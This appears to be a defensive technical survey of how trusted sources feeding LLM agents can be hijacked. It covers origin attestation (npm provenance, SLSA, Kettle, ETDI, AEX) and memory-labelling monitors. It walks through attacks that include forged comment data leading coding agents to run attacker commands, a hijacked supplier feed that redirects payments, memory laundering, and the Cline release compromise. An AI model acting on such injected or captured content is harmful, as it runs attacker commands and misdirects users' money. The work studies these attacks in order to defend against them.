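# Origin attestation and anomaly detection against hijacked trusted sources in LLM agent systems

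## What trusted-origin capture is and why identity checks pass it

An LLM agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model (LLM) and carries out the steps the model chooses, such as reading email, querying a database, editing code or sending a payment. Much of what an agent reads comes from sources its operator trusts, such as software publishers, suppliers, colleagues and the company's own records. In trusted-origin capture, an attacker gains control of what one of these sources emits while its name, keys and credentials stay valid, and the agent then acts on false content from a genuine source. The attack has no settled name in the literature, where it is described as a compromised trusted channel, a poisoned authoritative source or, for one variant, a rug pull. Two kinds of defence are relevant. Origin attestation gives the agent verifiable evidence of where content came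 from, and anomaly detection monitors a source for departures from its past behaviour.

### Agents, tools and injected text

The model inside an agent only produces text. It acts through tools, which are functions such as "read this issue" or "pay this invoice" that the surrounding program runs when the model outputs a request for them. The program keeps the user's request, the tool descriptions and every tool result in one body of text called the agent's context. It sends the context to the model, runs any tool call the model returns, appends the result and repeats until the model produces a final answer.

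Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An application such as a chat program or code editor acts as the host, and clients inside it connect to servers that offer the tools. The project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads of its main developer kits at close to half a billion a month in July 2026. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, stress that each server supplies its own free-text tool descriptions and that the model picks tools by reading them.

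Prompt injection is text placed in data that a model follows as an instruction. Shen and colleagues recount that in early 2025, attackers planted files in public GitHub repositories, and a developer's assistant that read one of them then copied data out of private repositories. The attack works because instructions and data share the same context with no enforced boundary between them. A captured source can cause harm without any instruction, simply by supplying a wrong number in a field the agent relies on.

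### What an identity check establishes

An origin is the party or channel that content comes from, such as a tool server, a package publisher, a database or a sender. An identity check uses a password, key, certificate or account to test whether content or a request comes from the party it names. An attestation is a signed, verifiable statement about where or how an item was made. For example, a build service might sign a record of the repository from which it compiled a package. Anomaly detection compares a source's current output with a baseline, which is the source's recorded normal behaviour, and flags the differences.

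Identity checks and attestations do not establish whether content is true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned agent memory, describes a system that gives every stored item a trust level based on the channel it arrived on. Assigning the level takes little work because nobody has to judge the content. But this also means an item from an untrusted channel may be accurate and an internal one wrong, so a defence built on these trust levels cannot be complete.

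*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) shows how easily a model treats proof of a publisher's identity as evidence that its claims are true. In the experiment, a coding agent chose between two software packages. The description of one, written by a legitimate publisher under its own account, contained a single false sentence about the other, for instance that its development had stopped. With no defence, the attack succeeded on all 72 pairs of packages. With a valid signature attached, it still succeeded on 69, and in half of the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although the signature showed only who had published the package.

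*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) reports a related effect in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Attesting the other agents' identities made a risky label more credible to the coordinating agent, and hiding identity cues helped more consistently. Louck and colleagues did not test a captured source, where someone else controls the publisher's account. If the effect also occurs there, passing an identity check makes a captured source more dangerous, because the model gives its content extra weight.

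### Spoofing and capture

Identity checks exist to stop spoofing, in which an attacker's content carries a false label that names a trusted origin. Because the label is false, a record somewhere usually contradicts it.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of trusted-origin capture in coding agents. A developer asks the agent to apply the maintainer's fix from a GitHub discussion thread. The agent fetches the thread, which includes the author name and role that GitHub attaches to each comment. It normally declines to run commands that strangers suggest. The attacker posts a comment from an ordinary account, using punctuation and field names that imitate the end of one comment and the start of another. The imitation comment carries a maintainer's name and role, along with a shell command presented as the fix.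 A strict parser finds only one comment, but the model interprets the text as two and has the agent run the attacker's command on the developer's machine.

The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three require the user's approval before running a command, but the explanation they display repeats the model's misreading, so the user would probably approve. Choi and colleagues also tested the weakness in isolation, and forged JSON fields succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases across six models. Forgeries with dollar signs in place of quotation marks still succeeded 38.8% of the time on GPT-5.2. In a test of complete agents running that model, ordinary instruction injection succeeded 0.2% of the time and forged data 49.1%. These models date from late 2025, and the rates on current ones may be quite different.

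Choi and colleagues assume that the tools and third-party services are honest. GitHub's record still names the attacker's account as the author of the comment, and the error arises only when the model reads that record, so a defence can check the record directly. When the researchers applied strict rules outside the model to track the source of every value, the attack's success rate fell to zero, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

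Suppose instead that the attacker has the maintainer's password and posts the same command from the maintainer's account. The author field and role are correct. A strict parser, a data-flow tracker and a careful human reader would all correctly conclude that the comment came from the maintainer's account. This is capture, and checking the label more carefully will not expose it.

### Four routes to capture

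An attacker can get control of a trusted origin in several ways, and each leaves a different identity check standing.

| Route | What the attacker does | Identity check that still passes | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen account or key | Signs in as the publisher, or signs with the publisher's private key | Login, publishing token, signature on the package or tool definition | The check tests possession of the credential, and the attacker possesses it |
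| Hijacked build pipeline | Slips altered files into the service that builds the package | The build service's signature on its build record | The genuine service built the package and signed the record |
| Lapsed name | Registers a domain that its owner let expire and runs a server there | The web address and the certificate for it | Certificate authorities issue certificates to whoever controls the name now |
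| Poisoned records | Alters entries in the database behind an honest service | The server's certificate, the access token, the signature on the response | The honest service did send the response, and the false value was already in its records |

Proposals for signing usually concede that signatures do not protect against a stolen key. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) argue in *ETDI*, a design for signed MCP tool definitions, that an impostor cannot forge a provider's signature without compromising the provider's private key.

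Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), the standard reference for build pipelines, is a specification that grades how far anyone can trust a build record. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes an attack on a build service that runs all of a project's builds on one machine. A malicious build waits for a legitimate one to start, then swaps its source files. The finished package contains the attacker's code, but its provenance, the record of its origin and the steps it passed through, lists the clean files. The specification's remedy is to isolate builds from one another, which prevents this attack if the service does it properly. A customer who checks only that the signature is valid can't tell whether the service did.

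The lapsed name is the weakest of the four routes for the attacker. Shen and colleagues describe a trusted MCP server whose domain expires. An attacker buys the domain, and every client then connects to the attacker's machine. The attacker does not have the old owner's private key, so a client that had stored the matching public key and required it would refuse the new server. The check passes only if the client ties its trust to the name, and Shen and colleagues report that MCP clients trust a server by its web address or local path.

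Poisoning records requires the least access, because the attacker needs only permission to write to one table, not control of the server or any of its keys. It counts as capturing a trusted origin when the operator relies on that origin as the authority for the values the records hold, as it does with a company's table of approved suppliers. A malicious comment on a public GitHub thread doesn't qualify, because anyone may comment there, and GitHub is a trusted origin for the commenters' names but not for what they write.

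### The rug pull

In a rug pull, the tool's own provider turns malicious. Bhatt and colleagues define it as a harmful change that the provider makes to a tool after the user has approved it. Their example is a wallpaper program with permission to use the internet and change the desktop. Weeks later, the provider changes the code on its server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds. The tool's name and version number stay the same, so the user sees no new request for approval.

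The term "rug pull" is used loosely. Bhatt and colleagues allow that an outsider who compromised the server might have made the change, and Shen and colleagues also use the term for a stolen maintainer account. The agent may receive identical content either way, but the defender's options are very different. After a capture, an honest owner can still deny having made the change, revoke the stolen key and publish a correction. After a rug pull, anyone who contacts the owner is contacting the attacker. SLSA acknowledges that its controls cannot directly mitigate a producer who sets out to harm its own users. Consumers need other grounds for trust, such as an active community that reads the source code or a company with a reputation to lose, and SLSA calls the choice "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

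### A supplier's bank details

For example, an agent might handle accounts payable for a company. For each invoice, it looks up where to send the money in a feed that the supplier publishes. The feed is a short signed record of the supplier's legal name, registration number and bank account number, with the date they take effect. The company approved the feed when it took the supplier on. The supplier edits the record through an online portal, which signs each new version with the supplier's key. An attacker steals a login session from a clerk in the supplier's finance department, replaces the account number and publishes the new version. The next morning, the agent picks up a genuine invoice for goods the company has received.

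The attacker wants to redirect a payout account. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a study of agent frameworks, considers an adversary who has this aim among others and controls only content. The new account number might then arrive in an email or a support ticket, and a framework can refuse to take payment details from there. In the supplier's case, the number comes from the one source that is supposed to provide payment details.

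1. The portal tests the clerk's session. It is genuine, because the clerk had entered a password and a second factor before the theft.
2. The agent connects to the feed's usual address and receives a valid certificate. The server is the one it has always used.
3. The agent presents an access token from the right issuer. Since July 2026 the MCP specification has required clients to validate the issuer before they redeem an authorization code, which blocks a mix-up between authorization servers. No such mix-up has occurred here.
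4. The signature on the record verifies under the supplier's public key, so nobody has altered the record since the portal signed it.
5. The date and version number are later than those of the previous record. This is a new publication and not a replay of an old one.
6. The legal name and registration number match the company's list of approved suppliers.

The last remaining check is the one the agent applies to its own data. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes one of the stricter designs. A monitor outside the model labels each item by the authenticated channel it came through, and before a payment it checks whether the payee's details derive from any untrusted items. If they do, it requires agreement from two independent trusted parties, such as an internal registry and a bank, or a fresh authorization from the user. The supplier's feed is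 a trusted channel, so the monitor finds no untrusted items and allows the payment without requiring a second party's agreement. Louck acknowledges that output from a compromised trusted channel still carries the trusted label, and that a fully compromised trusted tool is the main residual risk.

A filter for prompt injection finds nothing either, since the field contains an account number in the correct format. The company might notice that the number differs from last month's, but that comparison detects only a change, and honest suppliers sometimes change banks too.

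The failure has a simple form in terms of probability. For any check that the feed passes,

odds of capture after the check = odds before × P(pass | captured) ÷ P(pass | honest).

Both probabilities are close to 1 for every check in the list, so their ratio is also close to 1 and passing a check hardly changes the odds. A longer key or a second certificate multiplies the odds by roughly 1 again. The same checks are very useful against spoofing, because a forged feed would almost never pass them, and a company that dropped them would be open to much easier attacks. To detect capture, the company needs an observation whose probability differs between an honest source and a captured one.

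## Attesting where content comes from

Attestation can help reveal a hijacked source when the attacker controls only part of it. Someone who steals a publisher's password can upload a package, but may be unable to make the publisher's build service produce and sign one. If the publisher's releases normally come with a signed build record, a release without one is suspicious. How much this helps depends on what the publisher attests and what the recipient checks.

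### How npm signs a package

Making and checking an attestation takes five steps:

1. The producer computes a digest of the item, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single byte. With current hash functions such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest.
2. The producer writes a statement containing the digest and a claim about the item, such as which source code it came from, and signs the statement with a private key.
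3. A certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the matching public key to an identity.
4. The producer enters the signature in a public log, which records the time.
5. The recipient hashes its own copy, compares the digests, and checks the signature, certificate and log entry. It then compares the claim with a policy that lists what it will accept.

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has accepted signed provenance since a public beta that GitHub (2023) announced in April 2023. Since July 2025, according to GitHub (2025), npm has published provenance by default for projects that use trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts packages directly from a build workflow that the maintainer has named.

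GitHub's *Details on npm provenance* lists the steps in a release. The maintainer starts a workflow, a scripted series of build steps, on a service such as GitHub Actions. The service gives the running job an identity token, a short-lived signed record of the repository and workflow it belongs to. The npm program creates a new key pair and sends the public key to Fulcio, the certificate authority of the public signing service Sigstore, along with the token and proof that the program holds the private key. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate valid for ten minutes. The program signs the provenance statement, uploads it to Sigstore's public log, Rekor, and deletes the keys.

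The maintainer therefore has no long-lived signing key to protect. Someone who installs the package a year later, after the certificate has expired, can still use the log to check that Rekor received the signature within those ten minutes. A publisher can also search the log for signatures it didn't expect.

The statement begins with its subject, which in the sample in GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) is version 1.2.0 of the sigstore package, with its SHA-512 digest. Other fields give the builder, the repository, the workflow file and the commit, which is the exact snapshot of the source code. The npm program fills in these fields from settings on the build machine, which code running in the build can change. That code can't change the corresponding fields in Fulcio's certificate, so the registry compares the two before accepting the package. The registry also checks the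 digest, confirms that the build ran on a cloud-hosted machine from a public repository, and compares the repository named in the package's own description with the one in the certificate.

If everything matches, the registry signs its own attestation. npm's *Generating provenance statements* calls this a publish attestation and distinguishes it from the provenance attestation, which comes from the build. The publish attestation shows only that someone with a valid credential published the version.

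### Requiring the right builder and repository

Anyone with a GitHub account can obtain a valid Sigstore certificate for a workflow in their own repository. A recipient that accepts any valid signature will therefore accept an attacker's package, correctly signed under the attacker's own identity. GitHub's sample verification workflow has this gap, with a note marking the check on source identity as still to do. A stronger policy fixes the expected values in advance:

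accept only if the digest, signature, certificate and log entry verify, **and** builder = expected builder, **and** repository = expected repository, **and** workflow = expected workflow.

SLSA (2026) draws the same distinction. A consumer who requires a particular builder can detect a package that came through a non-standard pipeline, but one who accepts any valid attestation may miss it. Requiring the right repository also stops dependency confusion, in which an attacker registers an impostor package and hopes someone's build will fetch it. The attacker can't produce provenance from the real project's repository.

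The expected values have to come from outside the package. An impostor can put its own repository in both the package description and the certificate, and the registry's check that they match will pass. A company could confirm the builder, repository and workflow on the project's own site and record them when it first approves a package.

In *Kettle*, a design for attested builds, Arko and Asad (2026) explain that the recipient must compare the repository and branch with expected values, because whoever requests the build chooses them and may be an attacker. The build platform sets other fields itself, so they are as trustworthy as the platform. The commit matters too, because the code that a branch name such as "main" refers to changes over time.

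npm's ready-made check is weaker than this policy. npm's *Viewing package provenance* tells users to run "npm audit signatures", which verifies registry signatures and provenance attestations. The steps GitHub lists for the command don't include comparing the repository with one the user expects. The command also tolerates packages that have no provenance. In a run shown in *npm package provenance*, a post on the site of the Socket.IO project, it verified registry signatures on 22 packages and an attestation on one, with no error for the other 21.

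### The Cline 2.3.0 release

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose command-line version is available on npm. At 11:26 UTC on February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) reports that the main program was byte-identical to the one in version 2.2.3. The attacker had only raised the version number and added an install script that put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, Likhith (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of the compromised version.

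Rizwan traces the exposure to another agent, Claude, which Cline had set up to sort incoming GitHub issues with permission to run shell commands. Anyone could therefore inject instructions through an issue's title and work towards the publishing credentials. When a researcher, Adnan Khan, made the weakness public on February 9, Cline began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. The management page it used to confirm the change showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

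The token let the attacker publish, but the release had not gone through Cline's build workflow and had no provenance attestation. Uploads that the expected build platform did not produce are one of the threats SLSA is meant to counter. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) compares the registry entries for 2.3.0 and a nightly test build. The nightly has an attestation and lists GitHub Actions as its publisher, while 2.3.0 has no attestation and lists an ordinary user account. The registry signed both with the same key, so checking registry signatures alone would not have distinguished them. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged 2.3.0 within 14 minutes. It cites the missing provenance, the change of publisher and the install script.

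A missing attestation is a warning only if earlier releases had attestations, and accounts disagree on whether Cline's did. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases came through trusted publishing with provenance, but the registry data he quotes in support has no version number. Cline writes that versions from 2.4.0 onwards "now include" attestations, but does not say that any earlier version did. Khan's write-up, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), reproduces a message from six days before the attack in which Cline said that authorized Cline accounts had published all of its npm versions. The write-up also lists a stored npm token among the secrets of the nightly publishing workflows.

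Plate's nightly build isn't conclusive either, because it seems to have come after the attacker's release. Its version number ends in 1771330659, which as a Unix timestamp is 12:17 UTC on February 17, about 50 minutes after that release. Cline may have been partway through a switch to trusted publishing, but these sources don't establish that version 2.2.3, the stable release before the attack, had an attestation.

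Whether 2.2.3 had an attestation matters a great deal to someone comparing each release with the last. If it did, the lack of one in 2.3.0 was a strong signal, of the kind that monitoring services can turn into an alert. If it didn't, the new install script was the better clue. In either case, a policy that required an attestation from Cline's repository would have rejected 2.3.0, along with any legitimate release that Cline had published with a token.

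Cline could have made the stolen token useless by turning off publishing with ordinary tokens. npm still accepts these tokens after a project sets up trusted publishing unless the maintainer turns them off, which npm's documentation strongly recommends. npm also offers staged publishing, in which a workflow uploads a release and a maintainer must approve it with a second factor before it becomes public. The supplier with the hijacked bank-details feed could similarly have a second employee sign each change of account number with a separate key. The thief who stole one clerk's session could then publish a new number but could not produce the second signature.

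### Files and builds

A signature on a file's digest proves that the file is the one the key's holder signed. This catches a file substituted on a mirror or download server, but it doesn't show how the file was made. Build provenance links the file to its source code, and SLSA grades how reliable that link is in three levels.

| SLSA Build level | What it requires | What it takes to falsify the record |
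|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists, possibly unsigned | Writing a false record |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, such as taking over a build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys away from the build steps | Defeating the service's own protections |

npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2. The project's own code runs close to the signing credentials, so the recipient has to trust every developer who can influence the build. Level 3 moves that trust to the platform. One build must not be able to plant files in a cache that another build uses, read the platform's secrets or alter the environment of a later build. In May 2026, attackers used gaps of this kind to publish malware with valid level 2 attestations, taking an identity token from a build machine's memory even though npm's documentation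 describes such tokens as impossible to extract. GitHub offers a route to level 3 in which projects call a shared workflow instead of writing their own. SLSA points out that the recipient must then trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

Even at level 3, the recipient depends on the honesty of the company that runs the build service. Kettle replaces much of that dependence with evidence from the processor. It runs each build in a trusted execution environment, in this case a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that other software on the host can't read it or change it unnoticed. As the machine starts, the processor hashes each component it loads, from the firmware to Kettle itself, and adds the result to a running measurement:

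new measurement = H(old measurement ∥ digest of component)

Here H is the hash function and ∥ joins two values end to end. The final measurement depends on every component and their order. Kettle then fetches the source commit and the dependencies, compares each dependency with the digest the project has recorded for it, runs the build and hashes the output. It writes these digests into a provenance document and passes the document's SHA-256 digest to the processor, along with a random number from whoever requested the build. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the document's digest and the random number, using a key that no software on the machine can read.

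The recipient can verify all this without repeating the build:

1. The report's signature must lead back to the chip maker, AMD or Intel. The measurement must be on a list of known Kettle releases, and the random number must be the right one.
2. The digest in the report must match the provenance document.
3. The digest in the provenance document must match the file.

Anyone can rebuild Kettle's virtual machine from public source code and confirm that its measurement belongs on the list. The recipient therefore no longer has to trust the build operator or the download server, but must still trust the chip maker and the source repository. An attacker with physical access to the machine can defeat the scheme. Arko and Asad also note that attestation proves identity but not intent, so a backdoor in the source code passes with an accurate record.

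Kettle aims for level 3, but its protection against the project's own build scripts looks incomplete. Arko and Asad list a sandbox between Kettle and those scripts as future work. Until they add it, a malicious script that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to falsify the record, and protecting the machine from its host would not prevent that.

### Tool definitions

ETDI, designed by Bhatt and colleagues, applies the same approach to the tools an agent uses. The provider signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. When the client first sees the tool, it verifies the signature, asks the user for approval, and stores the version number and a hash of the definition. The client asks for approval again if the version is newer or if the hash has changed under the same version number, and it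 records the second case as possible tampering. If the server presents an older version, the client logs a warning and follows local policy.

This catches a provider, or a thief with the provider's key, who rewrites a tool's description after approval. It doesn't cover the code on the server. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the API contract, the formal description of the requests a server accepts and the responses it returns, so that changing the contract would also require approval. But the wallpaper tool in their rug-pull example could turn malicious without a change to its definition or API contract, and the client wouldn't request approval again. Only runtime enforcement of the tool's permissions or evidence about the code running on the server could expose the change.

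### Prompts and agent memory

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, sign the instructions that pass through an agent. A user might ask for an analysis of quarterly sales, from which the agent derives a narrower instruction to search a particular report for revenue figures. Each derived prompt contains its own signature, its parent's signature and the text of the user's original request. It also carries a policy, which combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organization:

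allowed(child) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organization)

denied(child) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organization)

Permissions can therefore only shrink from one prompt to the next. If the user's request rules out access to credentials, a malicious document may still cause the model to look for them, but the resulting prompt inherits the ban, so the system rejects the operation. A second model can also score how far a derived prompt has drifted from the original request.

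For the agent's memory, Rajagopalan and Rao use a hash chain. After each step, the system computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ∥ signature on the tool request ∥ result).

Changing, removing or inserting an earlier entry invalidates every later value. Each tool request also includes the memory's current sequence number, so an attacker can't replay an old signed request. The memory can hold proof that a required step took place, such as anonymizing customer data before the agent used it.

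Rajagopalan and Rao report that their defences detected all the attacks they tested, from six categories, with no false positives. The guarantees cover who issued an instruction, what it permits and whether anyone has tampered with the history. They don't cover whether a tool's result is true, so the chain would record the supplier's false account number and protect it from alteration. Controls inside the agent must separately track which stored items came from untrusted origins.

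### Responses from model providers

The model itself often runs on someone else's servers, and requests may pass through several intermediaries. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The auditors found 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used. Almost 46% of the endpoints they evaluated failed a test of whether they served the claimed model.

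AEX adds a signed attestation to each response. The client and the issuer, which may be the provider or a trusted gateway, each convert the request and the response to a standard text form and hash them, so differences in spacing or field order don't affect the result. The issuer signs the two digests together, and the client compares them with its own. When a response arrives in pieces, each piece goes into a hash chain that starts from the request, which exposes missing, reordered or added pieces. The client can also mark attestation as required. A service that can't provide an attestation should then return an error, which prevents an attacker from stripping the attestation out.

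A valid attestation proves that a trusted issuer linked the response to the request. An agent can use it to detect whether an intermediary altered a proposed payment on its way back from the model. Guan states that the attestation doesn't prove the response is true, that a particular model produced it or that the provider added no hidden prompt. Attestation takes little computing time. In tests on one machine with a simulated model, a simple request took a median of 2.3 milliseconds, and verification took about 0.5 milliseconds. Guan has not measured it on a production service.

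### The costs of attestation

The first burden of attestation is managing keys. Under ETDI, every tool provider must protect a private key and send the public key to clients through a reliable channel. An AEX issuer publishes its keys at a fixed address on its own site, but an attacker can do the same, so each client needs its own list of trusted issuers. After an issuer changes keys, it must keep the old public keys available for as long as clients may need to verify earlier responses. Sigstore's ten-minute certificates avoid most of this work, but they require defending the build workflow instead. Ordinary credentials also need care. Since deleting the wrong token, Cline has required its staff to test revoked credentials directly instead of relying on the management page.

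Adoption is also patchy, partly because of limits in the tools. npm doesn't generate provenance for packages built from private repositories or on CircleCI, a commercial build service, and trusted publishing doesn't work from a company's own build machines. Plate thinks inspecting attestations by hand is practical only for the packages a project uses directly. Those packages bring in hundreds or thousands of others, so he wants package managers to offer a setting that refuses versions without attestations, or versions that lack attestations earlier ones had. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier could check attestations once and publish a signed summary for everyone else. Many legitimate packages still have no attestation, so a blanket rule would block them, and a defender will usually have to set the requirement package by package.

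A recipient that has pinned a hash accepts only one exact digest, so even harmless changes cause trouble. Rebuilding the same source code can produce a different file, because compilers insert timestamps and file paths. Correcting a typo in a tool's description changes its hash, and under ETDI the user has to approve the tool again. Bhatt and colleagues recognize that these requests must not become a burden. A user who has approved twenty harmless edits is unlikely to study the next one closely. Even if a package hasn't changed, npm shows a provenance error when the project deletes its source repository or makes it private.

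AEX avoids many needless failures from harmless changes by letting the client choose how much of a request the attestation covers. The client can cover the whole request, leave out named fields such as a tracking number that a gateway adds, or cover only a chosen list of fields. A trusted gateway that rewrites a request can sign a receipt for the change. However, an attacker can alter any field the client leaves out without breaking the attestation.

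## Enforcing origin inside the agent

An agent can verify a signature and still lose track of which text was signed. The program around the model checks the signature, then adds the text to the model's context as tokens, the short fragments of text that a model processes. The supplier's account number produces the same tokens whether it comes from the signed feed or from a stranger's email. To use the number's origin in a payment decision, the agent needs a record of it that the model can't overwrite and an attacker's text can't imitate.

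### How the context loses a text's origin

Programs commonly put tags around each piece of text to show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model itself. But the tags are only more tokens, and a model may give them little weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate which role the model assigned to each token. When text in the style of the model's own answers appeared inside user tags, the probes scored it on average 92% as model output and 1% as user input. An attacker can therefore gain influence by imitating the style of a more privileged source.

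Models also mix up sources when nobody is attacking. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) gave models a pasted text followed by the user's typed comment, with nothing marking where the paste ended. Every model carried some of the comment into its edited version of the text. Boundary markers significantly reduced the error in 19 of 20 models but did not reliably keep the two parts separate.

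*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) explains why better training can't fully solve this. Suppose trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in one token stream, and the system decides what counts as a command using only those tokens and the model's own computation. The attacker can write in the same stream, so any boundary the model learns can be forged. Training may still make attacks rarer, but a guarantee requires a trusted component outside the model that records where each input came from and controls which actions run.

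*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) presents a system along these lines. A fixed program chooses the operation and any outside action from trusted inputs alone, and the paper proves that untrusted text can't change that choice. Untrusted text can still affect the wording of an answer, and Shkolnikov could only measure the system's resistance to this. With Gemma 4 26B, the defences raised the share of injections resisted from 27% to 94%. The share was 87% against attackers who adapted to the defences.

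### Labelling an agent's memory

Long-term memory adds a problem, because an agent may act on a text weeks after reading it. Louck gives the example of a web page that tells an agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves a note of this in its own words. In a later session the user asks about backups. The agent recalls the note, which by then looks like its own work, and sends the list.

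This is laundering, a transformation that hides the untrusted origin of content. Louck describes three ways to do it:

- **Summarization:** the agent paraphrases the attacker's text into a note of its own.
- **Tool echo:** a trusted tool receives the attacker's text and returns it as its own output.
- **Manufactured corroboration:** the attacker plants several items that agree with one another.

Louck's monitor, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), stores each memory item as five fields:

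(content, origin, scope, time of writing, action class)

The monitor labels each item's origin as "user", "trusted tool", "agent" or "untrusted external". It bases the label on the channel on which the item arrived and never on the text, so a web page can't gain trust by being worded as a bank notice. The origin determines the item's action class. Items from the user or a trusted tool get the class "act" and can trigger a payment or another consequential action. The agent's own notes get "inform", and untrusted items get "none".

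"Non-malleable" here means that rewording an item doesn't raise its trust. If the agent summarizes an untrusted page, the summary is also labeled untrusted. The monitor can't observe what happens inside most tools, so it labels a tool's output trusted only if the tool is on a list of authoritative tools and every input to the call was trusted. This rule is cautious. For example, if the agent queries a reliable database with a name from an untrusted email, the result is labeled untrusted even if it comes entirely from the database's own records.

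### The check before an action

When the agent proposes a consequential action, the monitor runs a short algorithm:

1. Take *v*, the value that matters for security, such as the payee's account number.
2. Collect *U*, the untrusted items retrieved from memory that push the agent towards *v*.
3. If *U* is empty, allow the action.
4. Otherwise, collect *C*, the independent trusted parties that confirm *v*.
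5. If *C* has at least two members, raise the trust of the items in *U* and allow the action.
6. If the user has freshly authorized this exact action, use up the authorization and allow the action.
7. Otherwise, deny the action.

Two parties count as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and share no upstream source of data. A company's own supplier registry and a bank's confirmation service could qualify, but two services from one vendor would not. The user's authorization covers the tool, the value and the amount, and can be used only once. If an attacker swaps the payee after the user approves, the authorization no longer matches.

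Suppose a new account number for the supplier arrives by email. The email is untrusted, so *U* isn't empty and the monitor looks for confirmation. The registry still holds the old number and the bank doesn't recognize the new one as the supplier's, so the monitor denies the payment unless the user approves it.

The algorithm never refers to the "inform" class, so Louck leaves it unclear whether a note the agent wrote from trusted material alone could set a payee.

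### How well the monitor resists laundering

Louck compared TMA-NM with three other kinds of defence on eight models from six vendors, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Content scoring checks whether an item looks trustworthy. Lineage tracking records which items the agent derived from which. Within a session, capability tracking labels each value with its source, as the research systems CaMeL and Fides do. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead.

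| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% |
| Capability tracking | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Content scoring and capability tracking did no better against laundering than no defence. Lineage tracking stopped manufactured corroboration but not summaries or tool echoes. TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts by each route, so the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate has an upper end of 2%. All five set-ups allowed every legitimate action that trusted parties had confirmed, so TMA-NM did not stop the attacks by blocking everything.

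The comparison is less favourable to TMA-NM than the table suggests. Louck wrote simplified versions of the rival defences. The capability tracker assumes that long-term memory is clean, so it was bound to fail on poisoned memory. Its 68% does not measure how well CaMeL or Fides works within the single session each was built to protect. The lineage tracker trusts an item when the evidence about its ancestry is inconclusive. In a test on three models, a stricter version that refused such items cut the success rate of summary attacks from 78% to 0%. But tool echoes still succeeded 74% of the time, and the stricter version blocked every legitimate action whose ancestry was unclear. No threshold tested for a content judge stopped all the attacks while allowing all the legitimate actions.

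Other tests support the central result. Louck attached the monitor to Mem0, a production memory system that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of episodes without the monitor and in none with it, because the monitor kept the origin labels in its own records, which Mem0 couldn't rewrite. When the origin labels were turned off, attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defense. Turning off confirmation by trusted parties let no attacks succeed but reduced task completion from 96% to 77%, since the agent could no longer act on legitimate outside information.

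The models in the main benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be more or less susceptible when undefended. The zero measured with the monitor in place should carry over better, because it depends on the origin labels, not on the model's judgement. But the benchmark gave the monitor each item's origin, whereas in a real deployment the monitor must work out which remembered item a proposed value came from. That step could fail if an agent pieces together an account number from several fragments in its context. Louck leaves full tracking of individual values to future work.

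### What the three theorems prove

Louck also describes the system in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave, and uses a program called TLC to examine every state that the specification can reach. The model is small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirming parties. The security property is that no item of untrusted origin may authorize a consequential action without two independent trusted confirmations or a fresh authorization from the user. Within this model, Louck proves three theorems:

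- **Insufficiency:** a monitor that decides from an item's content, or from a derivation record that depends on content, can violate the property. TLC finds a violation in three steps: write an untrusted item, paraphrase it, act on it.
- **Necessity:** if the monitor doesn't fix the origin when it writes the item, some reachable state violates the property.
- **Sufficiency:** a monitor that fixes the origin at that point, and raises trust only through the permitted confirmations, satisfies the property in all 3,270 reachable states.

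To go beyond the small model, TLC also checked that no single step can break the property from any state where the property and some basic consistency conditions hold. Louck argues by hand that the same reasoning applies to any number of slots and sessions, but the general case still lacks a fully computer-checked proof.

All these results assume that the monitor labels every channel correctly. Louck proposes supporting this assumption with certificates on both ends of a connection, access tokens tied to a particular service, or signed tool responses. These identity checks still pass when an attacker captures a trusted source.

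### The captured supplier

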